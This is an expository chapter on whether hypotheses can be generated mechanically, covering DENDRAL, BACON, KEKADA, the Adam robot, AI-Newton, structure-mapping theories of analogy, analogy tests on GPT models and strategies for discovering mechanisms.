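Hanson agreed with Popper that nobody could write a manual for making discoveries. In 1966 the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel gave a specific reason: theories usually contain terms that do not appear in descriptions of the data. Physicists, for example, explained tracks in cloud chambers by referring to electrons. Rules that led from data to theories would have to supply such terms mechanically, and Hempel thought no general rule could do that. His example was the suction pump, which cannot raise water more than about ten metres. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli explained this limit by proposing that we live at the bottom of a sea of air, whose weight pushes the water up. Hempel asked what rule could have produced this idea from facts about pumps.

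He made an exception for simple cases. If someone measures the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a mechanical rule can produce a formula whose curve passes through all the points. But that person has already decided to relate length to temperature, and the formula introduces no other quantity.

In 1973 Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, defended the idea of a logic of discovery. He argued that finding a pattern in existing data does not raise the problem of justifying induction, because it is a different task from predicting that the pattern will continue. In the string ABMCDMEFMGHM, for example, every third letter is M and the others run through the alphabet. Checking which letters repeat will usually uncover this rule faster than trying rules at random. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discovery is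 a search for the solution to a problem, and a logic of discovery can set standards because some search heuristics work better than others.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly argued in 1987 that the traditional objections to a logic of discovery fail, and that settling whether one is possible requires the theory of computation. From that point of view, Hempel's difficulty looks less serious, because a program can easily print symbols that were not in its input. It can even list every sentence of a formal language one after another, including those with terms that the data lack.

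Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, consider a program that generates English sentences as hypotheses. Such a program would be useless in practice. It would generate far too many sentences, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ strings of ten words. If it stopped at fifty words, it might miss a solution that needed fifty-one. It would also rely on grammar to generate sentences, whereas most of what an investigator knows about the problem concerns meaning. A useful search needs a much smaller language in which nearly every sentence is a sensible candidate, and organic chemistry had one.

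### DENDRAL: listing every molecule

DENDRAL was a set of programs that a group at Stanford University began developing in 1965. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted a way to identify unknown substances on Mars, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses. Their problem was to work out a molecule's structure, meaning which atoms connect to which, when chemists already know how many atoms of each kind it contains.

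The main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a substance with electrons to break its molecules into pieces, then sorts the electrically charged pieces by mass. The resulting mass spectrum has a peak for each mass, and the peak's height shows how common pieces of that mass are. Chemists have to work backwards from the pieces to the molecule.

DENDRAL worked in three stages to analyse a substance, such as one with the formula C₄H₁₀O (four carbon atoms, ten hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom).

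In planning, the program looked for clues in the spectrum to narrow the search. Its rules had the form "if these peaks are present, the molecule contains this group of atoms". The program kept one list of required groups and another of forbidden groups. The forbidden list started with about twenty groups that chemists considered unstable. Suppose the clues show that our substance is an ether, with its oxygen between two carbons.

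In generation, the program built every structure that the formula and the lists allowed. Carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. The carbons in C₄H₁₀O can form a straight chain of four, or a chain of three with the fourth attached to the middle. If the oxygen is bonded to one carbon and one hydrogen, the substance is an alcohol. Each carbon skeleton has two different places for the oxygen, so there are four alcohols. If the oxygen lies between two carbons, the substance is an ether, with either two carbons on each side or one on one side and three on the other. A group of three can attach by its end or its middle, so there are three ethers. The clue from planning reduces the seven structures to these three.

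A program can easily list the same structure more than once. If it attaches the oxygen to each carbon of the straight chain in turn, it reports four alcohols, but only two are different because the chain is the same from either end. Lederberg had devised a notation that gives every structure a unique name, and the group turned it into a method of generating structures. Extending the method to molecules with rings was much more difficult, but the group eventually proved that the extended method generates every structure exactly once.

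In testing, the program predicted a spectrum for each remaining candidate and compared it with the real one. In the simplest theory of the spectrometer that the group used, every bond breaks, one at a time. If we ignore the bonds to hydrogen, this theory gives the following masses for our ethers:

| Candidate | Structure | Masses of the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Diethyl ether | CH₃–CH₂–O–CH₂–CH₃ | 15, 29, 45, 59 |
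| Methyl propyl ether | CH₃–O–CH₂–CH₂–CH₃ | 15, 29, 31, 43, 45, 59 |
| Methyl isopropyl ether | CH₃–O–CH(CH₃)₂ | 15, 31, 43, 59 |

If the substance is diethyl ether, its real spectrum also has a strong peak at 31, because some pieces rearrange and break again. This peak could be mistaken for evidence against the right answer, because the theory does not predict it. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1980), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry*, describe a scoring method that avoids this mistake. A candidate lost points for predicting a significant peak that was absent, but not for failing to predict one that was present, since nobody expected the theory to explain every peak. Diethyl ether would therefore lose no points for the peak at 31, and its rivals would lose points for predicting a significant peak at 43.

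The group tested the programs on known substances, treating them as unknown. Some of the results show how much the constraints achieved:

| Substance | Chemically plausible structures | Structures left by the mass spectrum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threonine, an amino acid | 238 | 2 | Correct structure ranked first |
| Leucine, an amino acid | 3,275 | 288 | Correct structure tied for second |
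| 3-Nonanone, a ketone | 1,936 | 7 | Correct structure ranked first |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | One structure left after a further measurement |

The further measurement in the last case was the number of methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens), which chemists read from another instrument. The mass spectrum had left more than a million candidates, so the methyl count accounted for most of the narrowing to a single answer. The search guaranteed that no other structure fitted.

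Kepler found the shape of Mars's orbit by using the size and direction of each error to improve his next guess. The DENDRAL group tried to improve candidates similarly, by adjusting a structure to bring its predicted spectrum closer to the real one. This failed because a small change in a molecule can change its spectrum drastically, so the error was little help in deciding what to change. A complete list of candidates is most valuable in problems of this kind.

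### What the complete list was worth to chemists

Chemists used CONGEN, short for "constrained generator", more than any other part of DENDRAL. They entered constraints from any source of evidence, and the program listed the structures that satisfied them. It could treat a known group of atoms as a single unit and fill in its details later. In a demonstration that Lindsay and colleagues print, the chemist supplies the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine other statements, including that the molecule has no rings of three or four atoms. CONGEN first produces 18 rough structures, in which three of the units stand for larger groups. Expanding one of these gives 29 structures, and expanding the other two gives 47.

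The chemist Carl Djerassi, who worked with the group, explained in a foreword to the 1980 book why such a list matters. Chemists planning how to make a molecule need only one route that works, but chemists reporting what a molecule is must be able to claim that they have considered every structure compatible with the evidence. Van Fraassen said that comparing hypotheses cannot provide this guarantee.

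Without CONGEN, chemists often underestimated the number of possible structures by a factor of ten. The program also found alternatives to published structures. In one case, four others met the stated constraints and were chemically plausible.

In 1993 Lindsay and colleagues reported an informal check of about a dozen published papers. The program often found alternatives that fitted the published evidence, but in all but one case, later data showed that the chemist's structure was right. In the exception, the chemist agreed that he had overlooked a few of the program's alternatives and that they might be correct. Measurements of how often experts miss serious rivals are rare. This one was small, and the chemists may have relied on evidence they did not publish, but it suggests that experts' lists can be incomplete and still usually contain the correct hypothesis.

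This may be partly why few chemists ever used DENDRAL. Lindsay and colleagues add that the program was most useful when about a dozen to a hundred candidates remained. With only a few, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand, the problem was still unsolved.

### Learning the rules

DENDRAL's rules about how molecules break came from experts, and collecting them was slow. The group therefore wrote Meta-DENDRAL, which generated such rules from a set of known structures and their spectra. It first listed the ways each molecule could have broken to produce the observed peaks. It then searched for rules of the form "a molecule with this arrangement of atoms breaks at this bond", starting with rough versions. Finally, it merged overlapping rules, made rules more specific if they predicted peaks that did not occur, and made rules more general where this did no harm.

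Meta-DENDRAL produced five rules from the spectra of 11 amines (a class of nitrogen compounds), and chemists already knew all five. It produced eight rules for the estrogens, a family of steroid hormones. Five of these were in the literature and the other three were plausible. The group then turned to ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids for which nobody had published such rules. The program found eight rules for those with one keto group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen), eight for those with two and ten for those with three.

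These were new hypotheses about nature, more general than a claim about a single molecule but less useful for identifying molecules. The rules for ketoandrostanes with one keto group picked out the correct structure in only two cases, and in the others ranked it anywhere from second place to last. Both programs used the same basic method of planning, generating and testing, which Lindsay and colleagues thought might underlie scientific discovery in general.

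### BACON: finding a law in a table

The computer scientist Patrick Langley, working with Simon and others, developed a series of programs from the late 1970s called BACON, after Francis Bacon. These programs searched tables of measurements for laws. Four of their rules are enough to find Kepler's third law:

1. If a term has nearly the same value in every case, propose that it is constant.
2. If two terms give a straight line when plotted against each other, propose that linear relation.
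3. If two terms increase together, calculate their ratio.
4. If one term increases as another decreases, calculate their product.

Each ratio or product becomes a new term, to which the rules apply again. Let D be a planet's average distance from the Sun and P the time it takes to complete an orbit, with both equal to 1 for the Earth. The program begins with the columns D and P and calculates the others:

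| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P increase together but not linearly, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio decreases as D increases, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That increases as D/P decreases, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is nearly constant. The program proposes that D³/P² is always constant, which is Kepler's third law.

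The search is short because each result determines the next step. A program that tried combinations of powers at random would also find the law eventually, but it would calculate many useless terms first. BACON's rules could still fail, because someone has to decide how close to constant is close enough. The values in the last column differ by about 0.14 per cent, so a program with a stricter limit would reject the law on these figures, while one with a very loose limit could accept false laws.

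Lindsay and colleagues distinguish hypotheses that describe a regularity from those that explain it. BACON's result, Kepler's third law, describes how distance (D) and period (P) vary together but doesn't explain why. Newton's explanation required a force, which is not a combination of D and P.

### KEKADA: following up a surprise

BACON worked on data that people had already collected. KEKADA, a program that Simon and Deepak Kulkarni described in 1988, chose which experiment to do next. It simulated the biochemist Hans Krebs's research in the early 1930s on how the liver makes urea, the waste product that carries nitrogen out of the body.

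Krebs added various substances to slices of liver and measured how much urea the slices produced from ammonia. Ornithine, an amino acid, increased the output far more than he expected. None of the related compounds he tried had a similar effect, which suggested that something specific about ornithine's structure was responsible. Further work led him to the urea cycle, in which the liver uses ornithine and then regenerates it.

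KEKADA's central rule was to compare each result with an expectation and make any result that violated it the new subject of study. Other rules then suggested experiments, such as testing similar substances to see how widely the effect occurred. Together, the rules describe what an investigator can do after a surprising result but before having a hypothesis to explain it, which Peirce's 1903 schema lacked. Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Computational Systems*, quote Kulkarni and Simon's finding that Krebs had no clear hypothesis of a mechanism when he began following up the ornithine effect. A rough idea that ornithine mattered was enough to redirect his research.

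A result is surprising only if it differs from what was expected, so the rule depends on good expectations. Kulkarni and Simon supplied KEKADA's expectations and the chemical knowledge from which it built its hypotheses. They also knew the solution in advance, so it is difficult to say how the same rules would perform on an unsolved problem.

### Reasoning backwards by program

Abductive logic programming makes one kind of abduction fully mechanical. It uses a set of rules P, a set A of statements that the program may assume, and a set I of constraints. An explanation of an observation O is a set of assumptions from A that, together with P, implies O without violating I.

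For the puddle on the kitchen floor, the rules might be:

- The floor is wet if the dishwasher hose leaked.
- The floor is wet if the fridge drain is blocked.
- The floor is wet if the dog's bowl tipped over.
- The floor is wet if it rained and there is a gap under the door.

The program may assume any of the conditions, and one constraint is that a full bowl has not tipped over. The person reports that the floor is wet and the bowl is full. The program works backwards from the wet floor through each rule to the conditions that would cause it. It finds four explanations and discards the tipped bowl, leaving the hose, the drain, and rain together with a gap.

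This is the form of abduction that Peirce proposed in 1878, with an added step that checks the results. It has the same limit, because the program can suggest the rain only if somebody has written a rule about it. Sood and colleagues report that the method works well for diagnosis but poorly outside closed, well-defined subjects.

### Adam: a robot that tested its own hypotheses

Within a well-defined subject, the same kind of reasoning can produce hypotheses that nobody has tested. Adam was a laboratory robot that Ross King's group in Britain built to study the genes of baker's yeast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

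Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and an orphan enzyme is one that biologists believe an organism has, although they do not know which gene encodes it. Adam had a model of yeast metabolism written in logic, which listed the reactions and the genes known to be responsible for them, and a database of genes from other organisms. It proceeded as follows:

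1. It found a reaction in the model with no gene assigned to it.
2. It looked up genes that encode the enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. For each match, it proposed that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme.
3. It worked out what should happen if the proposal was true. A yeast strain that lacks the gene should have trouble making the products of the reaction, so adding certain nutrients should affect its growth differently from that of normal yeast.
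4. It chose experiments that would help decide between the hypotheses, grew the strains, measured their growth and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses.

In *Science* in 2009, King's group reported that Adam had formulated and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes. The experiments confirmed 12 for which Adam had no previous evidence. The group then checked some results by hand. For an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, Adam had proposed three genes, and laboratory tests on the purified proteins supported all three. The group also searched the literature and found that other researchers had already published strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The six are not new discoveries, but they are a useful independent check on the method.

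Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so 13 enzymes give some 78,000 possible pairs of gene and enzyme. Similarity to known genes reduced these to a number that the robot could test. Adam could propose only such pairs, so if a reaction in the model took place without an enzyme, or did not occur in yeast at all, every hypothesis Adam could generate about it would be false.

### Complete relative to a vocabulary

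DENDRAL has the same limitation, even though its generator is provably complete. One of the four alcohols with the formula C₄H₁₀O, butan-2-ol, exists in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms and connections, so the original DENDRAL listed them as one structure. It gave seven structures for the formula, where a chemist who distinguishes mirror images would count eight. The group later added a program that generated the different spatial forms, and the new list was complete relative to this larger vocabulary.

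A list can therefore be complete only relative to the terms and building rules that define the search space. But a limited vocabulary can still contain hypotheses that nobody has thought of. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected two sets of medical papers, one on fish oil and blood thickness and the other on blood thickness and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. No paper linked fish oil directly to the syndrome, so Swanson proposed that link, using only terms already in print.

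Hempel's objection concerns hypotheses that do need a new term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1985 that a computer can use only the concepts of the language its programmers gave it. DENDRAL fits this description. Its hypotheses refer to carbon atoms and bonds, while a mass spectrum records only masses and peak heights, but the programmers supplied those extra terms from a century of chemistry.

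A later version of BACON goes further. Suppose that someone connects three wires to two batteries in turn and measures the current (the figures are invented):

| | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Battery B | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The wires and batteries are identified only by name, with no properties listed. The program gives each wire a number equal to its current with battery A. It then divides each wire's current with battery B by that number and gets 2 every time. The numbers therefore describe a property of the wires that is not specific to one battery. Physicists call this property conductance, which was not in the data.

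This example shows that a rule can supply a term that the data lack. It only partly meets Hempel's challenge, because the rule just attaches numbers to objects already in the table. Torricelli, by contrast, explained the pump by introducing something new, the sea of air.

### Who chose the data?

Other critics think that the programs start too late. Donald Gillies argued in 1996 that such a program cannot determine which data are relevant, which quantities to relate, or what form of law to look for. BACON received the planets' distances and periods but not their colours or brightness, and its rules could build only certain kinds of formula. Kepler took many years to find his third law. In 1992 the cognitive scientists David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter similarly suggested that he might have needed a few hours if someone had given him a table of distances and periods and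 told him to look for a simple equation.

In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers were, and four of them found the law. Simon took this as support for BACON, because those four used heuristics similar to the program's. The result also supports the critics, since it shows that this part of the discovery does not require someone of Kepler's ability.

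One reply is that choosing the data can also be a search. KEKADA and Adam both chose their experiments, though from a range that people had defined. In another reply, Lindsay and colleagues divided discovery into choosing a language for the hypotheses and choosing a sentence in that language. They argued that scientists working within an established theory inherit the language and only have to choose a sentence, which is where DENDRAL helps. They admitted that they did not know how to engineer new vocabularies, but rejected the common view that no method underlies the creation of new terms. Their argument is a fair defence of DENDRAL as a model of much ordinary science, but it does not cover cases like beriberi, where the answer lay outside the accepted list of nutrients.

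In 2026 King still called it an unresolved challenge for machines to invent concepts that their designers had not specified. Many recent systems that propose hypotheses rely on language models, but some continue BACON's approach, including AI-Newton, which physicists at Peking University presented in 2025. They gave it noisy data from many mechanics problems but did not supply concepts such as mass, energy or force. The program defined its own terms, kept those that helped it state simple laws, and built further terms from them. It recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

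AI-Newton goes well beyond the wire example, because its new terms apply to many different experiments and its laws build on one another. But the researchers chose the experiments and the mathematical operations it could use to build terms, and they chose them for a branch of physics whose laws they already knew.

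## Hypotheses from analogy

Hempel asked what rule could have led Torricelli from facts about pumps to the idea of a sea of air. Part of the answer is that Torricelli knew that water presses on whatever lies beneath it, and he supposed that air does the same. This is reasoning by analogy, in which someone notices that one subject, the source, resembles another, the target, and proposes that a further feature of the source has a counterpart in the target. Peirce's abduction leaves open where a hypothesis comes from, and analogy is one place it can come from. Analogy also supplies terms that do not appear in the data on the target.

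The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from 1769. The English chemist Joseph Priestley knew that a charged hollow sphere has no electrical influence inside it. Likewise, a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it. Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so Priestley suggested, correctly, that electrical force does too.

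### Likenesses, differences and open questions

In the 1960s the British philosopher Mary Hesse described how such comparisons work, using some terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. One of her examples compares gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, such as moving about and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the colour and shine that billiard balls have and molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that molecules may or may not share.

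New hypotheses come from the neutral analogy. An investigator takes a property from it, supposes that the target shares that property, and works out how to test this. Maxwell assumed that gas particles, like billiard balls, are spherical and exert forces only on contact. These properties belonged to the neutral analogy until he dropped the assumptions. Torricelli's sea of air also had a neutral part. Pressure in the sea decreases towards the surface, so air pressure should decrease with height. In 1648 Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law tested this by carrying a tube of mercury up a mountain in central France, and the mercury stood lower at the top.

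Hesse set out analogies in two columns, as in her comparison of sound and light:

| Sound | Light |
|---|---|
| Echoes | Reflection |
| Loudness | Brightness |
| Pitch | Colour |
| Travels through air | Travels through ? |

The horizontal relations are the likenesses between the two entries in a row. The vertical relations hold within a column, and Hesse required them to be causal. For example, waves in the air produce echoes when they bounce off a wall. Physicists reasoned that since a medium is responsible for the other properties in the sound column, one is probably responsible for those in the light column too. They proposed the ether, a substance that supposedly pervades all space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether and found none, and physicists later abandoned the idea.

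### Which features to carry over

Any two things have countless features, so a reasoner needs some way to decide which ones to transfer. The American psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed rules based only on the form of what people know about the source. She distinguished attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). After pairing the objects in the source with those in the target, people

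1. drop the attributes;
2. try to keep the relations;
3. prefer relations that belong to a connected system, which she called the systematicity principle.

In the comparison of an atom to the solar system, the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. People don't infer that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. They do infer that it is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter, although the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. They carry over the mass relation because it belongs to a system that includes attraction, distance and revolution. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, whereas the sun's heat has no such connection with the orbits.

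Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a computer program. One of their examples starts with two short descriptions. In the first, a pipe joins a beaker to a vial. The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial, and this causes water to flow from one to the other. The beaker is also wider than the vial, and the water is a liquid with a flat top. In the second description, a bar joins a cup of coffee to an ice cube. The coffee is hotter than the ice cube, heat flows along the bar between them, and the coffee is a liquid with a flat top. This description does not include a cause of the flow. The program then works in four steps:

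1. **Local matches.** It pairs relations that have the same name. "Flow" matches "flow", and the greater temperature matches both the greater pressure and the greater diameter. Each match suggests others between the things related, such as pressure with temperature, beaker with coffee, and water with heat. In this example the program could also match attributes, so it paired water with coffee because both are liquids. It found 14 matches in all.
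2. **Global mappings.** It combines the matches into the largest consistent sets. Each item may have only one partner, and if two relations match, the things they relate must match too. Three mappings result. The first pairs pressure with temperature and water with heat, the second pairs diameter with temperature, and the third pairs only water with coffee and their attributes.
3. **Candidate inferences.** For each mapping, the program looks for statements about the source that involve matched items but have no counterpart in the target. In the first mapping, one such statement is that the pressure difference causes the flow. The program substitutes the matching items and proposes that the temperature difference causes the flow of heat.
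4. **Scores.** Every match receives a score, and a relation passes 80 per cent of its score down to the things it relates, so matches in a connected system gain most. The first mapping easily beats the others, which score 3.94 and 2.44.

The third step produces a new hypothesis about heat. If the second description had not included a flow, the program would also have proposed one, with placeholders for whatever flows and whatever it flows through. This goes further towards answering Hempel than BACON did, because the rule introduces things that are absent from the data on the target.

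However, the program's success depends on the descriptions it is given. It could match the two flows only because someone had described both with the word "flow", and seeing heat as something that flows is much of the discovery. Critics made a similar complaint about BACON. Gentner and her colleagues later wrote programs that build the descriptions from ordinary text.

The systematicity principle can also favour the worse hypothesis, because the form of an analogy does not show whether a shared feature makes the conclusion more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that there may be life on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is very cold today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars shares more of the connected structure with Antarctica. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate.

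### Finding the source

The program receives both the source and the target, but an investigator usually has only the target. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people notice a useful source that they already know. They used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must use rays to treat an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

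Before they tried to solve the medical problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In some experiments the students memorised the story, supposedly for a test of recall. Some also received a hint that a story they had read might help with the problem.

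| Condition | Students | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story memorised with two unrelated ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Story memorised with two unrelated ones, hint | 12 | 92% |
| Story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The groups were small, but the hint had a very large effect. Students remembered the story equally well with and without the hint, so those who failed remembered the solution but did not see that it applied. Starting on the medical problem before reading the story did not help, as only 35 per cent of those students found the solution without a hint. Gick and Holyoak concluded that failing to notice an analogy may be one of the main obstacles to using it.

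A source can also narrow the search. In one experiment, students who could consult the story while they worked proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, against 2.12 for students without a story. Only 2 per cent of those with the story thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 per cent of the others. In another version, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Of the ten students who read it, eight suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, although the problem ruled out an operation. Anyone worried about unconceived alternatives should therefore look for several sources, and list other ideas before consulting any of them.

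Gentner's theory suggests why good sources are hard to find. People are easily reminded of a case that is like the current one in most respects, but the two share so much that it is hard to tell which features matter. A distant case that shares only the relevant relations is more informative, but people are less likely to think of it because it looks different on the surface, as a fortress does from a stomach.

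Scientists at work seem to do better with analogies, mainly because they draw them from closely related subjects. For *How scientists think*, Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. He recorded their weekly meetings because he found that scientists often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed. In 16 meetings they used 99 analogies, between 2 and 14 per meeting. Most drew on the same organism or another one, as when someone compared the Ebola virus with the herpes virus. Only two came from outside biology.

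Dunbar's count of the analogies scientists used in meetings casts some doubt on famous stories of distant analogies, such as the story that Ernest Rutherford reached his model of the atom by thinking of the solar system. People may remember a striking comparison and forget many ordinary ones. But the count does not measure how valuable each analogy was, and it includes analogies that served only to explain a point to colleagues. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists' analogies often rested on shared structure rather than surface similarity, unlike those of people in many laboratory experiments on memory.

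A machine can find the source of an analogy when the likeness is measurable. Adam's proposals about yeast genes were analogies with other organisms, which it found by comparing gene sequences. The students had to rely on memory and failed to recall the source, and nobody has an equally good measure of the likeness between a fortress and a tumour.

### When an analogy is worth testing

Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans behaves logically like "has the same length as" among lines. If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first and third have the same colour. The same rule holds for lines of equal length. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect lines of equal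 length to do so.

Hesse set three conditions for arguments from analogy. The source and target must share observable features, the vertical relations in the source must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. These conditions rule out the swans but also some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed objects attract electricity, so he suspected that they would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and attraction to points, and concluded only, "Let the experiment be made."

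The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two more flexible ones in 2010. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the feature to be transferred, such as a causal link, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would prevent it.

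Bartha uses an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. To judge this hypothesis, we need to look at why the claim about rectangles is true. If the sides are a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A box with edges a, b and c has faces of area ab, bc and ca. The surface area fixes their sum, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. The rule about products also holds for three numbers, so the volume is largest when the faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube. The analogy leads to a proof because the reasoning about rectangles also works for boxes.

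A scientific analogy can satisfy both conditions and still mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks when they studied spectral lines, the separate colours of light that a hot gas gives off. They looked for lines whose frequencies were multiples of one basic frequency, like the harmonics of a musical note. In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney pointed out that three lines of hydrogen have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, and took them to be the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration.

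Stoney's ratio is correct, but he explained it wrongly. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer published a formula in which the lines' frequencies are proportional to 1/4 − 1/n², where n is 3, 4, 5 and so on. For n = 3, 4 and 6, this gives 20/144, 27/144 and 32/144, which is Stoney's ratio. For n = 5 it gives 30.24/144, which is not a harmonic. Quantum theory later explained the lines without any vibration like that of a tuning fork.

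Physicists in 1871 had good reason to compare atoms to sounding bodies, because sounding bodies have characteristic frequencies and nobody knew of a difference that ruled the comparison out. Bartha's conditions therefore help researchers decide which analogies to pursue, but acceptance has to wait for tests. An analogy is more dangerous when it also shapes the tests, because researchers may then collect only data that fit it. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) describes another misleading analogy, the attempt to understand chemical processes through processes of life such as putrefaction.

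### Analogy tests on language models

A machine that could both find sources for analogies and transfer the right relations might propose hypotheses across many subjects. Most tests have examined only the transfer. Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, solved puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change in the same way?" Most people answer ijl.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave similar puzzles to the language model GPT-3, along with number patterns and verbal analogies. It matched or beat university students on most of them. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tested GPT models on letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, which was unlikely to appear in the models' training text. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles also required counting positions in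 an unfamiliar sequence, which these models did badly. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people.

The reply is convincing about the letter puzzles, since a model can recognize the analogy and still fail to count. Both models are also several generations old, so their weaknesses are a poor guide to those of current models. But in these puzzles the source is printed next to the target, so the models did not have to find it, and neither did the structure-mapping engine.

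Webb, Holyoak and Lu came closer to testing the search for a source when they gave GPT-3 the radiation problem. The model did not propose converging rays on its own, but it did after reading the fortress story. When the story came with two unrelated ones, the model missed the solution, much as Gick and Holyoak's students had, until the researchers prompted it to consider the stories.

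## Hypotheses about mechanisms

Someone who cannot find a good analogy may still know what kind of answer to look for. Biologists usually look for mechanisms, which *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a cell copies its DNA, for example, the molecule's two strands separate. Each strand then attracts the chemical units, called bases, that pair with its own, forming two identical molecules.

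Each stage of a mechanism has to bring about the next, so a description with a stage missing is visibly incomplete. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, calls a missing component a black box if nobody knows what it does, and a grey box if biologists know its task but not what performs it. Adam's orphan enzymes are examples of grey boxes, since biologists knew the reaction but not the gene responsible. Kepler's third law doesn't describe a mechanism, so it has no missing components to identify.

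Philosophers have described several strategies for filling the boxes:

| Strategy | What goes in | What the investigator does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and localization | A system and something it does | Divides the activity into smaller tasks and looks for a part that performs each one | A claim about which part does what |
| Schema instantiation | An outline of a type of mechanism | Fills each role in the outline with specific parts and activities | A specific mechanism, or an outline with known gaps |
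| Modular subassembly | A stock of familiar components | Joins them so that each one supplies what the next one needs | A candidate mechanism |
| Forward chaining | An early stage | Asks what the properties of its parts allow them to do next | A candidate for the next stage |
| Backward chaining | A late stage | Asks what activity could have produced it | A candidate for the stage before |

### Dividing the work among the parts

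The philosophers Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), described decomposition and localization as fallible heuristics that guided much of biology. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) explains that investigators often begin by assigning a whole activity to one part, as the French physician Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. Many people took Broca to have located language in general. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Researchers often find later that the parts also influence one another through feedback. Bechtel thinks a simple first claim is useful because its failures show how to revise it.

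An investigator's list of the tasks a mechanism performs may be wrong. Someone who wanted a computer to keep a steam engine at a constant speed might list the tasks as measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. James Watt's governor does the same job with two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. No part of the governor calculates anything, so an investigator who looked for one that did would not find it. Bechtel, who discusses this example, advises investigators to find out what the parts do instead of imposing a list of tasks made in advance.

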